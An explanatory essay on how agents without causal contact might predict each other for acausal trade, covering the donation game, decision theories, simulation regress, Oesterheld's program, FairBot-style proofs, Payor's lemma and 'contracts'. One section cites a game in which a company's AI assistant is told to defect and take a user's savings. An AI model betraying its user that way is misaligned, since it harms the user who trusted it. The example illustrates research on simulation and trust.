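# Predicting other agents from summaries instead of full simulations

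## Why agents who cannot communicate must predict each other

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents with no causal contact. Neither can send a message, hand over goods or punish the other for a broken promise. Each does what the other wants only because it predicts that the other will do likewise. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The obvious way to predict another agent is to run a complete copy of it and watch what it does, but this fails if the other agent is trying to do the same. Several proposals therefore replace the copy with a summary, a short description of the other agent (its counterpart, from here on) that keeps only a few properties.

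Suppose two planets are so far apart that no signal from one will ever reach the other. The people on one planet care about forests anywhere in the universe, and the people on the other care about music anywhere in the universe. The forest-lovers could put on concerts by giving up a little forestry, and the music-lovers could plant trees by giving up a little music. If both do this, both get more of what they care about, but neither will ever learn whether the other did its part. Each has to decide using only an estimate of what the other will do and how that relates to what it does itself.

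The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an everyday example of the dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied in 1950. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it away. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, but if both keep their caps, both do worse than if they had swapped.

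### The donation game and its threshold

The simplest version with numbers is the donation game, which *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* introduces with two men who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood costs the donor c and brings the recipient a larger benefit b. Take b = 3 and c = 1, call giving "cooperating" and withholding "defecting", and player A's payoffs are these (B's are the mirror image):

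| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| A defects | 3 | 0 |

What A should do depends on which decision theory it follows. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. A's act has no effect on B's, so A uses the same probability p that B cooperates for both options. Cooperating is then worth 3p − 1 and defecting 3p. Defecting is worth exactly 1 more whatever p is, so a better forecast of B would not change a causal decision theorist's choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, run the same calculation for two identical deterministic agents and find that a causal decision theorist defects even against a perfect copy of itself.

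Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for. If A and B tend to choose alike, A's cooperating is a sign that B cooperates too, and A should use a different probability for each option. Let p₁ be the probability that B cooperates given that A does, and p₀ the probability that B cooperates given that A defects. Cooperating is worth bp₁ − c, and defecting is worth bp₀. So cooperating is better when

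b(p₁ − p₀) > c.

The difference p₁ − p₀ is the decision-relevant correlation, written Δ. The condition is then bΔ > c, so with b = 3 and c = 1, Δ must exceed 1/3.

Soares and Fallenstein say that the counterpart need not be a perfect copy, and that cooperating seems prudent against one who makes the same choice 90% of the time. In the donation game, p₁ is then 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, so Δ is 0.8, and cooperating is worth 1.7 while defecting is worth 0.3. If the counterpart makes the same choice only 60% of the time, Δ falls to 0.2 and defecting is worth more, at 1.2 against 0.8.

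Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already stated this threshold in terms of reliability. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if it foresaw that the chooser would leave a visible thousand dollars alone. Each of Lewis's two prisoners may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other declines to. This is a donation game with a benefit of a million and a cost of a thousand. Lewis averaged the probability that the two choose alike if A takes the money and the probability that they choose alike if A does not. An evidential theorist declines the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the cost divided by the benefit. Since the average equals (1 + Δ)/2, Lewis's condition is equivalent to bΔ > c. With his sums of money, the average need only exceed 0.5005, barely above chance, whereas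 in the running example it must exceed two-thirds.

Lewis would have taken the thousand. He held that a prisoner who takes it is a thousand dollars richer than he would otherwise have been, however alike the two prisoners are and however certain they are of choosing alike. Philosophers still disagree about this, and more evidence about B would not settle the disagreement, because a causal theorist can accept that Δ equals 1 and still defect. The size of Δ therefore matters in this game only to someone who rejects Lewis's position.

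Biologists use the same inequality for organisms that do not reason or hold beliefs about one another. In the model of *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, cooperators increase when rb > c, where r is a regression coefficient linking an individual's genotype to the genotypes of those it interacts with. For a pair of individuals and a trait that each either has or lacks, r is the difference between two conditional frequencies, as Δ is. Cooperators only have to meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance.

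Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), relies on a shared computation rather than on evidence. An agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. If B computes the same function, or has an accurate model of it, A supposes that B's choice changes along with A's, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe must give the same answer to the same sum.

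Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about correlations that don't come from a shared or modelled computation. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. On the usual reading, an evidential theorist refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion neither computes nor models her decision. In the donation game, a functional theorist should therefore count only the part of Δ that comes from a computation that A and B share or model in each other. How to measure that part is an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that no fully satisfactory formalisation existed, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) still lists a formal theory of logical causality among the things the approach would need.

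### Why mutual simulation never finishes

Δ can be high for two different reasons. The first is that A and B may be alike. Lewis pointed out that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, and that the correlation can exist without anyone making a forecast. The second is that B may act on a forecast of A, despite being nothing like A. For example, the music-lovers may plant trees if and only if they expect the forest-lovers to hold concerts. Trade between very different agents has to rely on such forecasts, and the regress begins with them.

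*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program simulates what the other does against it and then does the same in return, which seems like a sensible rule.

1. A has to find out what B does, so it runs a copy of B.
2. The copy of B has to find out what A does, so it runs a copy of A.
3. That copy of A runs another copy of B, which runs another copy of A, and so on.

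Every copy is waiting for an answer from the copy below it, and there is no lowest copy. None of them gets as far as choosing, and neither do the original A and B. (There are ways to make such a chain stop; in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), for instance, a program cooperates without looking with some small probability.)

This regress is a different problem from the amount of computation needed to run a large agent. Suppose a counterpart ignores A, calculates for a year on an enormous computer and then cooperates or defects. Simulating it takes a lot of computation, but the simulation ends, and a computer twice as fast finishes in half the time. The two programs above are each a couple of lines long and need almost no computation per step, but the simulation never ends, and a faster computer would only pile up copies more quickly. Ignorance is a further obstacle.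 Kovarik and colleagues' programs have each other's source code, while the inhabitants of the two planets have nothing like it and could not start a full simulation even with unlimited computing power and a guarantee that it would end.

Players could skip the simulations and just look for a pair of choices that fits both their rules, but this can also fail. If both players imitate each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the rules give no way to choose between them. If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, no pair fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both cases in its discussion of players who can see each other's intentions. A prediction method that avoids the endless chain of simulations may therefore still need a way to select one answer, and a reason to expect the counterpart to select the same one.

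### Summaries, and three tests for them

A summary can be defined as a map that assigns a description to every possible counterpart. A makes the same prediction for any two agents with the same description. At one extreme, the description contains the agent's whole decision process, and predicting from it amounts to full simulation. At the other, every agent gets the same description, so A can use only its beliefs about agents in general. The proposals of interest lie between these extremes and differ in which property of the agent they keep.

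A summary by procedure states the counterpart's decision rule, for example "B cooperates if and only if the other program is identical to itself". Kovarik and colleagues trace this rule back to the 1980s. The check is guaranteed to finish because it compares the two programs' source code without running either program. However, it requires the full source code, and both players must have settled on exactly the same program. Procedures can also reason about each other more loosely, and the essay *acausal normalcy* argues that nested arguments avoid the overflow that nested simulations cause. A summary by aims states what the counterpart wants and how capable it is of achieving it, for example "B wants as much music in the universe as possible and is very capable". Depth of reasoning is a different property, as in "B works out the best reply to someone who does not think about other players,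 and stops there".

Types come from John Harsanyi's model of games in which players lack information about one another. A type specifies a player's payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types, for example "B has the payoffs in the table and thinks it 80% likely that A has them too". A summary by class records only which group an agent belongs to, such as "B is a person trained in decision theory". Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, the view that similar reasoners should choose as if choosing for all of them, relies on such a class.

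Three questions can be put to any of these.

- Does the prediction finish? A short description is no guarantee. "B does whatever is best given its forecast of A" is a single line, and working out what it implies brings back A's forecast of B.
- Is the prediction accurate enough? How much is enough depends on the payoffs.
- Does the prediction preserve Δ? That is, once A knows only the description, does A's own choice still say anything about B's?

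Accuracy and Δ are separate requirements, though in some games treating them as one does little harm. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter should therefore hunt stag if they think the other will do so with a probability above 3/4. A good estimate of how often people hunt stag is enough to make this decision, and a causal decision theorist can use it as well as anyone.

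In the donation game, by contrast, a model can predict the counterpart's average behaviour very well even when Δ is zero. Suppose A knows that B comes from a population in which 95% cooperate, and that A's own choice gives no further evidence about B. The forecast "B will cooperate" is right 95% of the time, but p₁ and p₀ are both 0.95, so Δ is zero. Cooperating is worth 1.85 and defecting 2.85, so the evidential theorist defects along with the causal one. Lewis's average gives this case 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because the two agents choose alike 95% of the time if A cooperates and 5% of the time if A defects. Now suppose instead that half the population cooperates and that B's choice matches A's 70% of the time. A's forecast of B is now wrong 30% of the time, even after A takes its own choice into account. But Δ is 0.4, which is above the threshold, and cooperating is worth 1.1 against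 0.9 for defecting.

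## The case for simulating the counterpart in full

Running B's program requires fewer assumptions than any other way of predicting B. The simulation returns what B does, whatever B's reasons. Whoever writes a summary has to decide which of B's properties matter, and the prediction can fail if they decide wrongly. Suppose B loves music, is very capable, and has a bug that makes it defect whenever the cost c is an odd number. A simulation would reproduce the bug, which a description of B's aims and ability would leave out.

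Simulation also works on programs that nobody understands. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network. It may be impossible to prove anything about its output, but anyone with a copy can run it. The difficulty is the regress, and most work on avoiding it concerns program games.

### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the payoffs of the ordinary game. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it further in 2004. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different program.

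Tennenholtz used the copy-checking rule, which cooperates if and only if the other program is identical to itself. If both players of the donation game submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, that program defects and the other player gets at most 0. Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem" that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players can reach, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

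In the donation game that floor is 0, so the theorem allows many unfair outcomes as well as a fair exchange. For example, if A cooperates 60% of the time and B always cooperates, A gets 2.4 and B gets 0.8. Oesterheld used the 60% case in his podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). He has mixed feelings about the theorem because many of the equilibria it allows are very bad for somebody.

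The copy-checking rule is also fragile. Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space in either program breaks it. So does writing the same rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two civilisations that have never communicated would be very unlikely to write the same program character for character.

### Oesterheld's program

A less brittle rule is to run the counterpart and copy what it does, but if both players submit that rule, neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by having the program, with a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at its counterpart. Otherwise, the program simulates how the counterpart would play against it and copies that action.

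Suppose ε is 0.1 and both players submit this program. A's program has a one in ten chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs A's program again. The probability that the chain is still going after n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 12% after 20 runs and less than 0.003% after 100. The average length is 1/ε, or ten runs, counting A's own. B's program starts a separate chain with the same average length. The last copy in each chain cooperates and every copy above it repeats its move, so A and B both cooperate with certainty and get 2 each.

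Now suppose that B's program always defects. A's program cooperates blindly one time in ten, and the rest of the time it detects the defection and defects too. On average, B gets 0.3 and A loses 0.1. Oesterheld compares A's program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat also loses a little to a defector, but only in the first round.

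Whether cooperation is stable depends on ε. A player who faces this program gets 2 by cooperating and 3ε by defecting, so cooperating pays more as long as ε is below 2/3. Cooperating some of the time doesn't help either. If B cooperates with probability q, A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and B's payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q,

which rises with q whenever ε is below 2/3. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit for a game whose payoffs are those of the donation game plus 1. He includes 2/3 itself, where B is indifferent. He also notes that one of the two players can set ε to zero, because a single player's blind cooperation is enough to end the chain.

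With other payoffs the condition is b(1 − ε) > c. This is the inequality bΔ > c with Δ = 1 − ε, because the program cooperates with probability 1 against a cooperator and ε against a defector. A smaller ε raises Δ and reduces what defectors gain, but the chain of simulations takes longer.

| ε | Average runs per chain | Defector's payoff | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
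| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1/3 |

This doesn't carry over directly to acausal trade. In a program game, A's program reads the program that B's author chooses, so the author's choice causally affects what A's program does. A causal decision theorist would therefore submit a cooperative program too, and Lewis's argument for taking the thousand dollars doesn't apply. The music-lovers don't submit programs. They have to decide how to act when others may be predicting them, which is the question that divides causal from evidential theorists. Oesterheld told Filan that program games make the problem less philosophical by asking what code an outsider should write. He doesn't think anyone has fully settled how the two questions are connected.

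### What the program gets wrong

Filan was bothered that the program cooperates with a counterpart that always cooperates, earning 2 when defecting would have earned it 3. The simulation correctly shows that B cooperates, but not whether B would still cooperate if A defected, which A needs to know to estimate Δ. Running B against a program that always defects nearly answers this question, but B may respond differently to that program than to A.

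Oesterheld was less worried. If someone who knows the literature wrote B's program and it cooperated unconditionally, he would suspect that they had a reason for submitting it. They might have picked it at random from a set of programs, some of which simulate how A treats unconditional cooperators and cooperate only if A cooperates in the simulation. A can't tell whether it is playing the real game or being run in one of those simulations. Oesterheld agreed that one should defect against a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it.

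Another complaint in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* is about running time. With ε at 0.01, two programs call each other a hundred times on average to reach an answer that was never in doubt. Oesterheld suggested a compiler that recognises two such programs, draws the length of the chain at random and skips the calls. That would work, but A would then be predicting B from B's decision rule, which is already a summary.

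With three players, the program may never finish. Each copy has to simulate two others, so with ε at 0.1 each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the tenth generation has an average of about 357 runs. The generations only shrink on average if ε is above 1/2, and then the program acts without simulating anyone most of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* fixes this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program acts at once if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it crosses that number off and runs the others on the rest of the list. All the copies reach the first number below ε at the same depth, so they all stop there.

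With the shared list of random numbers, these programs can reach essentially everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Programs that rely on simulation alone can't do this without the list. Suppose A and B both have to punish a third player for cheating. If each uses its own random numbers, A may simulate a history in which the third player cheated while B simulates one in which nobody did, so A punishes alone. Players with no causal contact have no obvious source of shared random numbers. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to players who have to learn each other's private information before they can cooperate.

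### When simulation has a price

If only one player can simulate the other, there is no regress, and the question is whether the forecast is worth the effort of producing it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium and Alice walks out.

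Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn in advance what it will do. This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, Bobble still defects so often that Alice walks out without simulating. In the other, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating.

These numbers make each side indifferent between its two options. Trusting blindly gains Alice 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, or $16,250 on average. Simulating gains her 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets $150,000 one time in six, for an average of $25,000.

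Alice simulates five times in six whenever the price of simulating is between zero and $20,000, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble defects less often as the price falls, by one percentage point for each $1,000 reduction. Above $20,000, the only remaining equilibria are those in which Alice walks out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this generalises. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. Simulation can do harm in other games. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain. In another example, two partners could start a business, and one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other partner could simulate the password holder, they would learn the password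 and steal the money, so the password holder refuses to start the business and both lose out.

The donation game isn't a trust game in this sense. The simulator in their model always chooses its own best reply, which in the donation game is to defect whatever B does. A forecast of B would not help such a player, even if producing it took no resources. Oesterheld's program secures cooperation because it is committed to copying the move it simulates its counterpart making.

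### Storing results instead of nesting simulations

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about programs that reason about each other, argues that nested simulation is an inefficient way for distant civilisations to reach agreement. One reply is that the simulator can avoid nesting. When the simulated B needs to know what A does, the simulator can give it a stored result from another simulation instead of starting a new copy of A.

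Suppose two players each copy the other, and the stored entry is "A cooperates". Running B against this entry gives "B cooperates". Running A against that result gives "A cooperates", which matches the stored entry, so the process ends after two runs. Each entry needs only one run, with no nested simulations.

However, no simulation produced the first entry. If it had been "A defects", the two imitators would have settled on mutual defection just as quickly. The reply answers the complaint about nesting, but someone still has to choose a starting point, and the prediction is only right if the real B behaves as though it had started from the same place. In Oesterheld's program, the clause about cooperating blindly sets the starting point, and at least one of the two programs has to include it. The reply also suggested that agents would probably combine simulation with reasoning, since each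 is likely to bring diminishing returns.

### What full simulation requires

All of these methods need the program that the counterpart will actually run. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the counterpart could supply fake code or change its code after sharing it. It may also want to keep its code private. Oesterheld told Filan that in practice one usually doesn't see the other side's full source code. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from reality, which Kovařík and colleagues expect to become harder to ensure as situations get more complicated and agents more capable.

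Full simulation is most feasible when the agents have a common origin. If several factions on Earth sent probes to different parts of the universe, each run by software whose design all the factions knew, the probes could still simulate one another long after losing contact. The forest-lovers and the music-lovers have no such shared history, so each would first have to work out which program to run to simulate the other planet. That would require the kind of theory that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

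The computing power needed for simulation also grows with the amount the counterpart uses. With ε at 0.1, A's chain contains nine simulated runs on average, about 4.7 of B and 4.3 of A itself. If a run of B takes as much computation as a run of A, each decision takes A about ten times the computation of a single run, on average. If a run of B takes a thousand times as much as a run of A, each decision takes about 4,700 times as much as a single run of A.

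## Predicting from the decision procedure: proofs and shared rules

Critch proposes that, instead of running nested simulations, each civilisation write out an argument about the other. He claims that this takes much less computation, because a nested argument can end where a nested simulation overflows. For example, repeatedly replacing x with the right-hand side of x = 10 − x gives 10 − (10 − (10 − …)) without end, but solving the equation algebraically gives x = 5 in two lines. Similarly, a simulator has to run A again when B's choice depends on A's, whereas someone writing a proof can state that dependence and work out what follows from it.

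### From exact copies to proofs

The copy-checking rule already predicts B from B's decision procedure, but it depends on the text of B's program rather than its behavior, so a single extra space defeats it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and compares a population of different CliqueBots to a war between cliques. CliqueBot's programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of each one in advance.

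Barasz and colleagues replace it with FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof must start from Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are enough because logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

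Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This result is not obvious. Each FairBot needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is programmed to go first, so it seems that both will fail to find a proof and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, without giving hints, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

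The proof relies on a theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ p for "p has a proof" and □p for the statement, inside the proof system, that p has a proof. Löb's theorem then reads:

if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

A sound proof system can meet this condition only for statements that it can prove anyway, though one would expect a good system to prove of any statement that if it has a proof, it is true. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

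Let p be "the two FairBots cooperate with each other". If p has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates. This implication, □p → p, can be proved from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem p has a proof, and both programs cooperate once they find it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives that a pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the donation game, no program can get more than 2 against a FairBot, because a FairBot only cooperates with programs that cooperate back.

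The result depends on the programs searching for proofs of cooperation. If each program instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, both would defect, even though this rule sounds more generous. This is because the argument above still works with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

### How much of the program the prediction needs

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues explain this with a class of programs called "modal agents". A modal agent's choice depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards some simpler programs, and a single formula of provability logic describes this dependence. They prove that when two modal agents meet, their two formulas determine what both agents do, and two of the researchers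 wrote a program that computes the result. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) therefore describes the contest as one in which programs read a description of each other's behaviour instead of each other's code.

When both agents are modal agents, a predictor can therefore use the formula as a summary of the program without losing accuracy. FairBot's formula amounts to "cooperates with X if and only if X provably cooperates with FairBot". CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it responds differently to two programs that behave identically.

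Like Oesterheld's simulating program, FairBot has the weakness of cooperating with programs that would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test, cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof needs the additional axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. When the opponent is FairBot, for example, PrudentBot has to show that there is no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic could show this by itself, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for a consistent system of this kind.

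In the donation game, the programs on the left earn these amounts against the programs along the top:

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Barasz and colleagues defend taking the 3 with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated and made the person much sicker but didn't, so with suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus "cooperated". Nobody thinks the person therefore owes it to the virus to infect others.

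No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, since an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues also describe a family of increasingly slow variants of FairBot. They say that any modal agent that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest of these, but they left out the proof because it was too long for the paper.

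### Payor's lemma

The FairBot argument is short only because Löb's theorem does most of the work. Counting the proof of the theorem itself, Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* puts the total at about 18 lines, and presents a lemma by James Payor that needs about 6:

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), also by Critch, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy.

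The proof uses two rules about □. First, if p is provable, then it is provable that p is provable, so ⊢ p gives ⊢ □p. Second, if p → q and p are both provable, then q is provable.

| Step | In symbols | In words | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | If x is true, then "if anything, x" is true. |
| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. | Both rules, applied to step 1. |
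| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. | The assumption. |
| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 together. |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | The group is provably trustworthy. | The first rule, applied to step 4. |
| 6 | ⊢ x | The group cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5. |

In this proof, no agent has to consider what the others think about what the others think. The statement x appears inside at most two boxes.

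To apply the lemma to three players A, B and C, let E be "A, B and C all cooperate", and let □E mean that all three players' proof systems can prove E. Each player cooperates if it can prove □E → E, that is, if it can prove that a proof of group cooperation would lead to group cooperation. If all three can prove this, they all cooperate, so E is true. In symbols, that is □(□E → E) → E, which is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so E has a proof and everyone cooperates. These players don't need the shared list of random numbers that Oesterheld's program needed to be sure of finishing with three players.

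A comment under Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) compares the rule to an assurance contract, under which donors pay for a project only if enough others sign up. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and the lemma shows that if everyone signs, the project gets funded.

Readers of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* worried that a player might cooperate for no good reason. The statement "if □E, then E" is true whenever □E is false, so a player who could prove that no proof of E exists would cooperate. Suppose C always defects. E is then provably false, but to prove that E has no proof, A would have to prove its own system consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. A therefore can't prove "if □E, then E" and defects, as it should.

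That defence assumes all the players use equally strong systems. If A's system has the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and B's system is plain Peano Arithmetic, A can prove that B has no proof of E. Then □E is provably false, A's test succeeds, and A cooperates with a group that contains a defector. The theorem still guarantees that three players who follow the rule all cooperate, but A is no longer protected against a player who doesn't follow it.

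Payor described the idea behind the lemma in the comments. Alice tries to predict Bob and finds that his decision depends on what he thinks she will do. She should then notice that she is about to settle that question herself, rather than model another level of reasoning. She asks whether Bob would cooperate if her cooperation were provable, and cooperates if he would. Payor prefers this to the argument from Löb's theorem because he wants agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it.

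### Agents with finite resources

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as a logical formula, and it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Real agents have to stop at some point, so Critch studied a version that looks for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none, in work published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. If k is too small for any useful proof, two of these programs defect against each other. Löb's theorem doesn't determine what happens at larger values of k, because its □ covers proofs of any length.

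Critch proved a version of the theorem with explicit limits. Let p(k) be a statement about a program with limit k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, if f grows fast enough. In a proof system designed for easy checking, f need only grow a little faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit is k, which grows much faster than that, so two FairBots with a large enough limit cooperate.

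Critch showed that the result extends to programs that are nothing alike, provided each meets a fairness condition. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate once both their proof-length limits pass some threshold. The theorem establishes that this threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

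This supports Critch's claim about overflow, because the chain of copies is gone and a bounded program always finishes. It is harder to say whether arguments take less computation than simulations. A proof may be short and easy to check, but finding one by trying every string requires an enormous search. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters. Barasz and colleagues concede that even finite versions of their agents might need intractably long computations. An agent that can find the right argument without trying everything does save computation, and Critch presumably has such agents in mind.

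### What the proofs need to know

Proofs preserve Δ very well when they are available. If B is a FairBot and can prove A's choice within its limit, B cooperates exactly when A does, so Δ is 1. With Oesterheld's program, Δ is only 1 − ε. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. A causal theorist would say that one of them could print "defect" and get 3, because the printout has no effect on the other computer. Critch replies that this outcome can't occur, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects.

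Because FairBot relies on proofs, it may defect against an agent that would have cooperated, but it never cooperates with one that defects, so it never ends up with −1. For example, if B is a large neural network that would cooperate, but nobody can prove it, FairBot defects and the two miss a trade worth 2 each.

For separated agents, the bigger difficulty is that a proof about B has to start from a description of B. Barasz and colleagues name the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setup. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The forest-lovers can prove that both sides can cooperate if the music-lovers run PrudentBot and have the forest-lovers' program in front of them. But they can't prove that this condition holds, and no theorem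 about PrudentBot makes it more probable. If they give the condition a probability r, and think that otherwise the music-lovers' choice has nothing to do with theirs, then Δ is r, and r has to exceed 1/3.

A probabilistic version of the logic would help, but Löb's theorem doesn't carry over well. Someone can be confident that their belief about tomorrow's rain is accurate and still think rain is unlikely, so trusting a belief no longer leads to holding it. Demski adds that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile, because small differences in the strength of the agents' proof systems can decide whether they cooperate, even if both agents consider both systems almost certainly sound. He thinks Payor's lemma is more promising. His *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proves a probabilistic version, but he hadn't satisfied himself that its assumptions were reasonable. Yudhister Kumar's *Self-Referential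 Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) claims another, though Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" while standing by some of its core intuitions. A civilisation with only rough guesses about its counterpart couldn't safely rely on either version yet.

The players also need to agree on what counts as cooperating. Demski notes that the group rule above is a fixed strategy for a game in which "cooperate" already has a meaning. The forest-lovers and the music-lovers would first have to agree on how many concerts a forest is worth. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem. In games with several reasonable agreements, using programs like FairBot turns the game into a bargaining problem but doesn't show how to solve it.

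### Contracts

A looser version of the view, from online discussions of acausal trade, does not rely on proofs about the counterpart. Each large agent lets a small computation, called a "contract", decide one aspect of its behaviour. Laws, social norms and moral principles work like this among people. They shape a narrow part of many people's behaviour in the same way.

For example, the contract might be a procedure for deciding what share of a civilisation's resources should go to things that distant civilisations value. The forest-lovers and the music-lovers both run it and act on its output. They don't need to simulate each other, because each can understand the contract completely without understanding the other planet, or even itself. Running the contract only requires reasoning about the class of agents that might be running it, not a detailed picture of either planet, and for some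 purposes a rough count of those agents would be enough. Agents with no contact would have to find the same contract independently, perhaps because it is among the simplest procedures that any of them would consider. In practice they would give some influence to many contracts at once.

If both planets follow the contract, Δ is at its maximum. The contract gives the same answer wherever it runs, so a functional decision theorist can count the full correlation.

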